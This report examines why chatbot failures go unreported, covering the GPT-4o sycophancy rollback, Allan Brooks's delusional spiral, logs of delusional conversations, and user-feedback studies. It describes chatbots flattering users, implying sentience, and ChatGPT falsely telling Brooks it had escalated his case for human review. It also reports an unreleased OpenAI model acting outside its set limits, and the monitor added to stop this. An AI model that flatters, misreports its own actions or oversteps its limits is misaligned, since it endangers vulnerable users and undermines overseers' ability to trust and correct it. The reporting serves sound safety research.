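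The new model did well in offline evaluations. Users in the A/B test liked it and, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to return to it daily. But some of the in-house experts who try out each new model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No launch test measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made their work part of the release process.

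Accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to prolong conversations and too lavish with praise. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the warning was much more specific than a vague feeling. In both accounts, the company launched the model anyway because it gave more weight to favourable numbers from users.

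OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started almost immediately. One user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday, the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday 28 April it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

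Ordinary users therefore exposed within days a failure that OpenAI's tests had missed, but they didn't need a long history with the model to do it. A tester with a list of silly business ideas could have found the café reply before launch, so the case is weak evidence that developers need longer tests. It is much better evidence that users' approval can't replace a test for flattery. A thumbs-up records what someone thinks of one reply, often before they have acted on it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted relying too much on short-term feedback and not fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

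The cause is clearer here than in most case reports because OpenAI could roll back the update. It is less certain which part of the update was responsible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's teams blamed the heavy weight given to exchanges users had liked, whereas in its published account OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes. OpenAI also wrote that stored memories had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

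The rollback restored a version from late March, which OpenAI described as more balanced. But that version was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had publicly called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback removed the sudden jump in flattery that users had loudly objected to, but left the milder flattery of the previous month.

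OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let hands-on testers' doubts block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to offer some models to volunteers in an "alpha" phase before launch, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes address the missing test and the ignored warning, but they don't remove the commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI says it tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful to people.

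### Allan Brooks and the false report

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian who ran a small business, fell into a delusional spiral while using GPT-4o in May 2025, after the rollback. In this pattern, as Stanford HAI describes it, a person offers a grandiose, paranoid or imaginary idea, the model affirms it or helps to build on it, and the belief grows without the resistance that a friend or therapist would normally provide.

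Brooks had no history of mental illness. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that the conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours over about three weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission, says the episode lasted nearly a month. On either timeline, Brooks averaged more than ten hours a day.

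*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) recounts how ChatGPT persuaded a user that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT treated supposed signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die, and encouraged him to build a tractor beam and to warn the US National Security Agency about flaws in the internet's security.

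Brooks finally broke free with help from Google's chatbot, Gemini, which hadn't taken part in the weeks of conversation. But Gemini was also a different model, so the case can't show whether a fresh ChatGPT session would have worked as well. The experiment with Lee's invented conversation suggests a fresh session might have helped, since GPT-4o's replies became riskier as the conversation history grew.

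#### What OpenAI's own tools flagged

In March 2025, OpenAI and MIT released a set of classifiers, programs that label messages, for studying emotional well-being in ChatGPT conversations. Adler later ran some of them on Brooks's transcripts. Zeff (2025) reports in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

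Probably nobody at OpenAI saw these warnings while the conversation was happening. Adler told Nolan that the company had classifiers that could detect the problem, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Zeff says it is unclear whether OpenAI was running them on conversations at the time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

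In *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, Landymore quotes Adler's view that "the concerning signs were there" for anyone who used the classifiers. That seems right, but Adler already knew which transcript to check. GPT-4o agreed with many users that spring, so to pick out Brooks in advance, OpenAI would have needed to know how often the classifiers also flagged harmless conversations.

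#### What happened when Brooks complained

The other warning came from Brooks. When he realised that ChatGPT had been encouraging a delusion, he told it to report the problem to OpenAI. It replied that it would escalate the conversation immediately. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it replied that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

These claims were false, because ChatGPT couldn't request a human review or see whether an automatic system had flagged the conversation. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years but found the claims convincing enough to ask the company whether ChatGPT had gained these abilities. OpenAI confirmed that it hadn't. A false promise like this is a failure in the narrow sense, and a more trusting user might have waited for a reply instead of complaining elsewhere.

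Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team. He described severe psychological effects, offered the full transcripts and warned that other people might not escape as he had. After an automated screening message, the team told him how to change what ChatGPT called him and remembered about him. He objected and asked for the safety or legal team. The next reply explained that models can make things up and suggested giving bad answers a thumbs-down. He then sent files of excerpts, but still got no sign that anyone had read them.

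The support team received a clear report but, as far as Adler could tell, didn't pass it on to anyone who could act. Adler has some sympathy for the staff, since OpenAI gets a huge number of questions and many support workers aren't prepared to help someone in crisis. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the model's responses to people in distress.

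The transcripts are good evidence of what happened because they preserve both sides of the conversation, but they can't establish that Brooks would have stayed well without ChatGPT. He had no earlier mental illness, which makes that more plausible, but a first episode can have other causes.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

Brooks later helped connect researchers with others who had had such experiences. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users. *DelusionEval*, a separate work, had newer models continue transcripts of this kind.

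Participants uploaded some of the logs through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people emotionally harmed by AI. Journalists referred some participants after investigating the events described in their chats. The researchers excluded logs that weren't in English, were hard to read, or showed no evidence of delusions. Delusions therefore appear in all 19 because of how the logs were selected.

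About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, though the researchers couldn't identify the model for nine participants. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the average was about 82, so a few must have been very long.

After reading samples of the logs, the team settled on 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as claiming to be sentient or expressing romantic interest. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, then read every message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted. The table gives some of the results.

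| Behaviour | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot claims that others admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |

The judge agreed with the majority of human readers on 77.9% of 560 test labels. Its kappa was 0.57, not far below the 0.61 among the human readers, but only 0.08 on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. Because of the stakes, two researchers checked every message that the judge had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 marked suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked violent.

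When users sent suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. It discouraged violence after only 16.7% of violent messages. These figures come from a small number of messages sent by people whose conversations had gone badly, so they can't be used to estimate how chatbots respond in general.

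#### What longer conversations had in common

Moore and colleagues predicted how much of a conversation remained after each message. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the conversation continued for more than twice as long as after other messages. When the chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer.

This result means that romance and claims of sentience were more common in conversations that turned out long. It doesn't show that chatbots behaved worse as conversations went on, because the calculation held constant how far through the conversation each message came. For example, a message at the halfway point has 20 messages after it in a conversation of 40, and 50 in a conversation of 100. Romance and claims of sentience may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved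 may have raised these subjects more often. The researchers accept both possibilities.

In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. The chatbot was therefore at least going along with users, but these figures don't show whether the user or the chatbot started the romantic exchanges.

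The logs are most useful for showing how particular cases developed. One person began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Another had the chatbot write a text that would preserve its personality, then pasted that text into new conversations. Starting a new session, an obvious remedy for failures caused by accumulated context, won't do much for a user who carries the context over by hand.

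Press reports describe a similar course. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) summarises a review by the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues of 17 cases reported in the news. In some of them, harmless practical use progressed to a consuming fixation. Some of Moore and colleagues' participants had appeared in the media, so the two sets of cases may overlap.

Neither collection includes people who talked to a chatbot just as much and stayed well, so they can't show which features of these conversations predict harm. Moore and colleagues note that many of their codes also fit harmless chats and warn against using them to diagnose a chat as delusional.

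### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. Their teenage son had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before taking his life. That month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that the model's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training can degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that breaks its rules after many messages over a long time.

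By this account, accumulated context causes the safeguards to weaken. The company's admission is stronger evidence than another individual case would be, because the company can see far more conversations than any journalist can. But the company did not estimate how often safeguards failed or after how many messages.

In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a new set of long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail in them. The company estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in longer conversations. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory worked on an outside comparison that month, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI's spokesperson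 replied that the company had made meaningful improvements in that area.

#### Fifty cases or half a million

OpenAI also estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Neither number measures how many people ChatGPT harmed, because journalists find only cases that someone is willing to discuss, and OpenAI's estimate includes people who would have been ill anyway, some of whom ChatGPT may have helped.

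Detecting such people automatically is difficult because they are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. At a rate of 0.07%, a million weekly users would include 700 such people. The classifier would correctly flag 630 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 other users, so only about 6% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI makes the same point using a test for a rare disease. A small error rate could also account for much of the 0.07%, as with the disempowerment rates for Claude.

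Georgetown Law (2025) criticises the company for not explaining its method in detail or committing to regular updates. Santa Clara University quotes Adler's more general worry that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that make them look good. The figures may still be right, but outsiders would need the data to check them.

#### What OpenAI changed in 2026

By May 2026, OpenAI was also working on dangers that become clear only across several conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious risk. The company keeps them for a limited time and gives them to the model only when relevant to a serious safety concern. If someone mentions wanting to die in one chat and asks an ambiguous question in another, the note should let the model see the question in context.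 Although stored memory can make a model more sycophantic, OpenAI uses it here as a safeguard.

In tests imitating high-risk situations, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean going from 20% safe responses to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. The company still describes recognising risk that emerges over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

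Human reviewers now have a larger role as well. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name a friend or relative whom the company may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. A warning can then reach someone who can help, but only if the user has signed up.

In July 2026, Michael Lines sued OpenAI over weeks of conversations that allegedly led him to believe first that he was Jesus and then that ChatGPT was God. According to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026), the logs show that ChatGPT persisted even after Lines said he was worried about being delusional. If that is accurate, Lines himself gave ChatGPT an explicit warning. One lawsuit can't show whether such cases have become rarer.

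### A long-running model inside OpenAI

A model can also build up a long history while working alone. In 2026, some OpenAI staff had access to an unreleased model designed to work independently for very long periods. It had already disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the model sometimes acted outside the limits set for it, in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured.

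Part of the difficulty was that each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. Testers face a similar problem with Ibrahim and colleagues' example of a student with an AI companion. But OpenAI's model was breaking explicit limits, so it failed in the narrow sense.

This time the company acted on what it saw and paused access to the model. That was easier than in April 2025 because only a limited group was using the model, under monitoring, and the people who noticed the problem worked for the company. They could also point to concrete incidents, which are harder to dismiss than a feeling that a model is slightly off.

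OpenAI then turned the incidents into new adversarial tests. It reports that improving the model's performance on these tests also made it safer in use. OpenAI had also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the new model to retain them. A new monitor follows the whole course of a task and can pause it so the user can inspect it.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. A replay doesn't always reproduce the same behaviour, so some of the original problems may not have recurred.

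The case supports trying a model on real work with a small group before a wide release. It is weaker evidence that only real work could have exposed the problem, because at least one incident occurred during an internal evaluation. OpenAI says tests designed for shorter tasks can miss what a persistent model does, so longer tests before release might have found some of the same failures.

By the time of the July account, staff had been using the model again for several weeks without any serious breach of the safeguards. This is more reassuring if they used it heavily, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks.

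## Who reports failures and who does not

OpenAI's staff could tell colleagues directly when the long-running model overstepped its limits, and the company paused it. Most people who use a chat model have no such connection to its developer, and their reports go through several stages before anyone can act on them.

### A report as a chain

A developer hears about a failure from a user only if five things happen. The user has to notice the failure, blame the model rather than, say, their own wording, decide the failure is worth reporting, and find somewhere to report it. Then someone at the company has to read and understand the report. The share of failures that the developer hears about from users is the product of the probabilities of these five steps, each calculated among the cases that passed the previous steps.

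Suppose a model produces two kinds of failure 10,000 times each in a month. Users notice 50% of the spreadsheet formulas that give a wrong total, but only 2% of the cases where advice has drifted towards what they want to hear. For both kinds, 80% of the people who notice blame the model, 10% of those think a report is worthwhile, half of those find a channel, and the company registers half of the reports they send. The company therefore hears about 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2%, of the failures that users notice. That is 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 100 wrong totals and 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 4 cases of drifting advice, a ratio of 25 to 1 for two equally common failures.

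These numbers are invented, but the last four don't affect the ratio if they are the same for both failures. They may well differ: if only 20% of the people who notice the drifting advice blame the model for it, the company gets one report and the ratio becomes 100 to 1.

A model can also appear to improve when users notice or report fewer of its errors. If users stop checking their totals and notice 10% of the errors instead of 50%, reports fall from 100 to 20 even though the model makes just as many mistakes.

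### What long use does to the first links

A wrong total stays hidden until someone adds up the figures, and people who trust a model have less reason to do so. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, testers who had already answered many permission requests refused less often. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker evidence of the same pattern, from interviews with 16 people about how they respond when a chatbot goes wrong. One relied on "a gut check" instead of reading every line, and another copied answers without thinking when short of time. The participants mostly described the effects of deadlines and low stakes, so the interviews show how little some people check but not whether they check less as trust grows.

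Gradual change is even harder to notice because there is no single moment when the model fails. Marta would have had to compare the reply on day 30 with one from a month earlier to see that the model's advice about her café had shifted. A new user who received both replies on the same afternoon might have spotted the difference at once.

Flattery also makes failures less likely to be reported, because it leaves the user satisfied. Some Claude users who adopted a false belief acted on it, for example by moving house or filing documents. Sharma and colleagues found that even then, most expressed continued belief rather than regret, so they saw nothing to report.

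People still notice and object to some failures after long use, however. Ten of the 16 people interviewed for *Feedback by Design* complained that chatbots lose track of the original goal, and experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners do. Someone who gave an instruction in the first week can see in the third week that the model is ignoring it. With flattery, the user has no such instruction to check the model against. Several interviewees did say that chatbots agreed with them too readily, but they were answering a researcher who had asked what goes wrong. Long use probably changes which failures people report more than it stops them from reporting failures at all.

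### Noticing a problem without mentioning it

Even a user who notices a failure may not say so. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people chatted with a model about tasks of their own choosing and privately noted what they thought of its replies. In one conversation, an inexperienced traveller asked for help preparing for a trip and got a standard checklist. The traveller complained in a private note that the reply was generic and overlooked the conference they were going to, but their next message only asked for a structured breakdown. An analyst reading only the transcript would see a satisfied person asking for more detail.

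The interviewees in *Feedback by Design* gave several reasons for not giving feedback. Some found it hard to explain why an answer was wrong. Others thought it quicker to repeat the request, try a different model or do the job themselves. One stopped giving feedback once a model had got basic things wrong more than twice. The five people with little experience using chatbots for complex tasks often gave up because they didn't realise they could give feedback.

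Product design partly explains why some users don't report failures. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 AI products that ask users for feedback, including ChatGPT, Gemini and shopping assistants. Common problems were feedback forms that were hard to find, unclear terms, and little attention to what users would gain by filling in the form. The study left out products with no feedback form, so its sample probably makes the industry look better than it is.

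### How few people give feedback

The easiest way to give feedback is to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) covers nine weeks of use of a coding assistant inside Google. A sample of 372 developers sent about 36,000 messages but rated only about 200 replies, or 0.6%. Only 2% of conversations included a rating.

The same developers often showed what they thought in their messages to the assistant. A model labelled the tone of about 7% of these messages (roughly 2,500) negative and 1% positive. The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with 85% of the negative labels. Unhappy developers therefore told the assistant about its failures far more often than they told Google.

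Estimates of how often people criticise a model during a conversation depend heavily on what counts as criticism. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues cite a dataset in which just under 4% of ChatGPT conversations contained feedback (about 39,000 of 1.02 million). Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled 109 conversations by hand for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. In 30 of the 34 conversations they took from WildChat, the user's second message contained feedback.

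The figures differ so much partly because Liu and colleagues looked only at conversations that continued after the first reply, and because they counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback. In one of their examples, a user asks the model to label the vertical axis of a chart. The user may be complaining that the chart is incomplete, or may have thought of the label only after seeing the chart.

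Users rarely praise a model. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) puts praise, such as a simple "thank you," at 1.25% of user messages and explains that satisfied people often end the conversation without comment, as do many people who have given up. When Liu and colleagues read the messages that had led to praise, they found users congratulating a model for complying with a request it should have refused. In one collection, many users were trying to jailbreak the model and used praise as encouragement. Training a model to earn more praise would therefore reward some of its worst replies.

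People give much more feedback when asked. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial in which participants were supposed to send feedback after each completed analysis. They sent 96 reports for 111 conversations. They had agreed to join a small trial of a professional tool, so a public chatbot is unlikely to get close to that rate. But the contrast with 0.6% suggests that much of the usual lack of feedback comes from not asking for it.

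#### Who clicks and who can use the result

Some users are more likely than others to give feedback. A survey of ChatGPT users in *Constraining Participation* (2024) suggests that the feedback buttons appeal more to frequent, experienced users who know something about AI. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, notes that if people who do one kind of work are more critical than others, the model's ratings for that work will be lower even if it performs equally well. The study therefore also used an AI judge to label whether the model had completed each task.

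Timing distorts the ratings too. According to *Constraining Participation*, ChatGPT's interface didn't let people revise their feedback. If Marta gave the answer about her café licence a thumbs-up, she couldn't take it back when the council rejected her form eight days later.

Some reports are also of limited use to anyone except the user who made them. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), an AI judge classified only 47.9% of the critical feedback in real conversations as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the feedback helps that user but doesn't mean the first recipe was bad.

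Useful feedback can still get lost when an AI judge evaluates the result. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise replies that users had criticised, with and without seeing the criticism. The larger of two models fixed the problem 89% of the time when it saw the criticism and 70% when it didn't. In cases where only the revision based on the criticism fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time. A developer who relied on such a judge might conclude that user feedback is worthless.

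The 34% figure is shaky because another AI judge decided which revisions counted as fixed, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with a human (a kappa of 0.24). Agreement was much better (0.81) on replies the researchers had damaged on purpose, but there the judge picked the repaired reply 55% of the time, a poor result when one of the two replies contains a known error.

Human staff can also fail to act on the reports users send. Allan Brooks wrote to OpenAI in detail and got advice about settings. Users of Gemini, Claude and Mistral have posted that their feedback or support emails went unanswered.

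### What people post in public

Those posts come from *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven families of chatbots, written between November 2022 and June 2025. A language model extracted the problems people described and sorted them into seven categories from NIST's framework for managing AI risks. On a test set of 200 items that the researchers had labelled, it chose the right category 87% of the time.

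| Category | Examples | Share of reported risks |
|---|---|---|
| Validity and reliability | Invented sources, misunderstood requests | 58.4% |
| Accountability and transparency | Confusing design, unanswered complaints | 16.4% |
| Security and resilience | Service disruptions, jailbreaks | 9.3% |
| Safety | Dangerous advice, emotional over-reliance | 6.4% |
| Fairness | Stereotypes | 4.5% |
| Privacy | Data that users can't delete | 3.9% |
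| Explainability | No clear reason for an answer | 1.2% |

Li and colleagues suggest that people mostly report what is immediately apparent in daily use. Everyone affected by a service disruption, for example, notices it at once. Unfairness is much harder to notice. A recruiter whose model slightly favours men sees only choices that look reasonable, and so has nothing to post about. The low figure for fairness is therefore weak evidence of how often models are unfair.

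The way the researchers gathered the posts also skews the results. They took top-ranking posts, which favours stories that other readers found interesting or funny. Of the 51 forums they searched, 31 were about AI or particular chatbots, where enthusiasts and technical users gather. Li and colleagues also warn that older people and non-English speakers may be under-represented. The percentages are based on mentions, so a problem that one person describes and fifty others argue about can outweigh a problem that fifty people had but never discussed.

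Users occasionally report slow failures. One person with ADHD wrote that when they believed they couldn't do something, chatbots had only helped them work around it and had never questioned the belief. To notice this, they had to look back over many conversations and see a pattern in replies that were each helpful. The post is good evidence that some users can do this, but it can't show how many others have had the same experience without realising it.

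### People missing from the data

Unhappy users can also just leave. Suppose 40 of 100 new users are dissatisfied and 30 of those quit. The share of dissatisfied users falls from 40% to 14%, even though the model hasn't changed. Any study of people who have used a model for months includes only those who stayed.

There is weak evidence that dissatisfied users quit. Google's developers were slightly less likely to return to the coding assistant in the second month if their messages had been negative in the first (a correlation of 0.15). Nam and colleagues included only people who had made more than ten requests, so the sample excluded anyone who gave up sooner. Among 139 ChatGPT users in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), those who had used it for longer were a little more satisfied (a correlation of 0.18). This may be because dissatisfied people had quit, or because long-standing users had learned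 to get better answers.

Other people keep using the model but don't appear in the logs researchers study. OpenAI's study of replayed conversations left out temporary chats, business accounts and users who had refused to let the company train on their data. People probably choose temporary chats for the subjects they most want to keep private, such as an illness or an affair, and business accounts probably contain more confidential work. If so, the logs under-represent some of the conversations where bad advice would matter most. Nobody can check this from the logs. The exclusions protect people's privacy, so developers shouldn't simply remove them.

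Studies that recruit volunteers lose people at every step. More than 500 people answered the screening survey for the two-week chatbot study by Jain and colleagues. The researchers invited 80, enrolled 50, and analysed data from 38. To qualify, people had to have used a language model on at least four days in the previous week, for at least 15 minutes a day, so a student who had given up on chatbots after a bad experience couldn't take part.

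The researchers excluded six people who finished but failed the survey's attention checks. This is normal practice and improves the quality of the answers, but in a study of how people overlook a model's mistakes, it might remove the people who overlook the most. Participants could also delete messages they didn't want to share. Only six did, deleting 14 queries in all, so this mattered much less than who joined the study.

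### The same problem with medicines

Drug regulators have dealt with missing reports for decades. Many countries rely on spontaneous reporting, in which doctors, nurses and pharmacists decide whether to notify the authorities when they suspect that a medicine has harmed a patient. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed studies that compared these reports with reactions detected by other means, such as hospital monitoring, and found a median under-reporting rate of about 94%.

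Serious harm can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, of which only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff had submitted reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Because reporting rates vary this much, multiplying the number of reports by a standard factor would give badly wrong estimates of total cases.

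The first link, recognising the problem, seems to matter a great deal here too. In a survey described in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 43 of the 55 health workers who had never reported a reaction said they would have done so if they had ever recognised one. They may have overstated how readily they would report, since only about half of the people who had reported a reaction said they always did. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* notes that reactions staff recognise at the bedside may still never reach the national system.

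The comparison with chatbots has limits. A trained clinician usually reports a drug reaction in somebody else, whereas the person who would report a chatbot's failure is often the one whose judgement it has affected. Unlike a skin reaction, which a doctor can diagnose, advice that has slowly become too agreeable has no standard diagnosis. Developers may also update a model several times a year, while a medicine keeps the same formula for years.

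Exposure is also harder to measure for chatbot users than for patients taking a drug, because a conversation has no standard dose. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) estimated under-reporting for two eye medicines by comparing spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 daily doses used in a study that actively looked for them.

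AI developers have one advantage over drug companies because they have a record of many of the conversations in which failures occurred. For all these reasons, the 94% figure is a warning about relying on volunteers to report harm, not a usable estimate for chatbots. Regulators still value spontaneous reports because a handful may be enough to reveal rare and unexpected reactions that trials missed, although they can't show how common a reaction is.

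### Estimating what both methods missed

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate how many failures nobody has found. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check how many in a second catch are marked. If few are, the lake must hold many more fish than they marked.

For a chatbot, the two catches could be user reports and a search of the logs. Suppose that in one month users report 40 failures, analysts find 60 in the logs, and 12 appear on both lists. The analysts found 12 of the 40 reported failures, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all failures, the total is 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200. The two lists contain 88 different failures, so about 112 are on neither. The estimate is rough because the overlap is only 12, and a standard formula gives a 95% range of about 120 to 265 for the total.

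The calculation assumes that the two methods are independent, meaning that a failure is equally likely to turn up in the log search whether or not a user reported it. This is unlikely because an error that makes a user angry is easier for the user to notice, and the anger in the transcript makes it easier for an AI judge to detect. Conspicuous failures then appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

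The worst case is a failure that neither method can find. If the model flattered users into bad decisions in another 1,000 conversations, and the users were pleased and the judge saw nothing wrong, the lists would still contain 40, 60 and 12 failures. The estimate would still be 200, but the true number would be 1,200. This is a serious weakness because Potts and Sudhof classed most failures in their sample as invisible to anyone who relies on complaints.

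The estimate can also be too high. If business customers complain more readily than other people but their conversations are missing from the logs, many reports cannot be matched, and the overlap is too small. The same happens to the estimate if analysts fail to recognise that a vague complaint and a logged conversation describe the same event, or if the AI judge's list includes false alarms.

Developers can reduce some of these errors by restricting both lists to the same group of users, matching cases by conversation and having people confirm the judge's findings. These steps don't help with failures that please the user and look fine to the judge, so an estimate of 200 is at best a minimum.

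## How developers could collect these findings systematically

Developers can't rely on complaints to find failures that please users, or on AI judges to find failures that look fine in a transcript. To find both kinds, a developer would have to follow some of its users for months, ask them what happened after they closed the chat, and turn what it learns into tests for the next model. Most parts of such a programme already exist, but mainly in separate studies, and no developer appears to run them all together.

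### A panel followed for months

The programme starts with a panel of users who agree to let the developer follow them for perhaps six months. They should join when they open their accounts, before they have formed habits. University researchers have followed new Replika users for 12 weeks. OpenAI plans to let volunteers try some models before launch, and those volunteers could join a longer study.

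The panel has to be fairly large. Suppose a failure affects one user in 500 by the sixth week of use. The chance that it appears at least once among 1,000 users is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86.5%. If 300 people drop out before it could occur, the chance falls to about 75%. For a 95% chance, the developer would need about 1,500 people still taking part in week six, and would have to recruit about 2,140 if 30% drop out.

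This assumes that the people who leave are like those who stay. If 60% of the people heading for the failure left early, perhaps because the model had begun to worry them, a panel that started with 1,000 people would have only a 55% chance of including a case. Somebody also has to recognise the failure. If the diaries and the AI judge together catch half of all cases, the chance of finding one among 700 remaining users is about 50%. Even if nobody overlooks any cases, the chance of three or more among those 700 is 17%, so a panel this size is too small to measure the failure's rate well, though it can be enough to find the failure.

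Mitchell and colleagues propose that such studies use questionnaires psychologists have already tested, on subjects such as loneliness, excessive trust in automation, confidence in one's own abilities and well-being. Psychologists designed these for people, so researchers would use them to measure the user and treat the model as the intervention. Mitchell and colleagues also discuss estimating the scores from what people write, which would spare users the surveys, but warn that such estimates are weak and may hold only in the setting where researchers developed them.

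The panel also needs a comparison group. The developer could create one by switching memory off for some randomly chosen members among those who agree to it. If Marta's group stopped consulting other people and the group without memory didn't, memory would be the likely cause.

### Transcripts and a second question

Each panel member's transcripts need a short note about what the person wanted and what came of it. Ojewale and colleagues already pair transcripts with notes, but their students wrote about each conversation only once. Developers would need to ask a second time to catch an answer that proves wrong a week later.

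In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested BITE, a browser extension that prompts users to rate an AI's answer twice. The first prompt appears after a conversation on one of nine subjects, such as travel or job applications. BITE then monitors Gmail for an email that seems related to the conversation. When one arrives, BITE shows the user the old conversation again and checks whether they would still give the answer the same rating.

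Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust rating for the answer changed 40 times and fell in 32 of those cases (p = 0.045). The researchers tested five kinds of rating, so one result at that level could easily be luck. One participant's account is more persuasive. She was satisfied with ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and confidently repeated it to colleagues, one of whom pointed out that the policy no longer existed. A chat log would not have shown the error, because she learned of it after the conversation ended.

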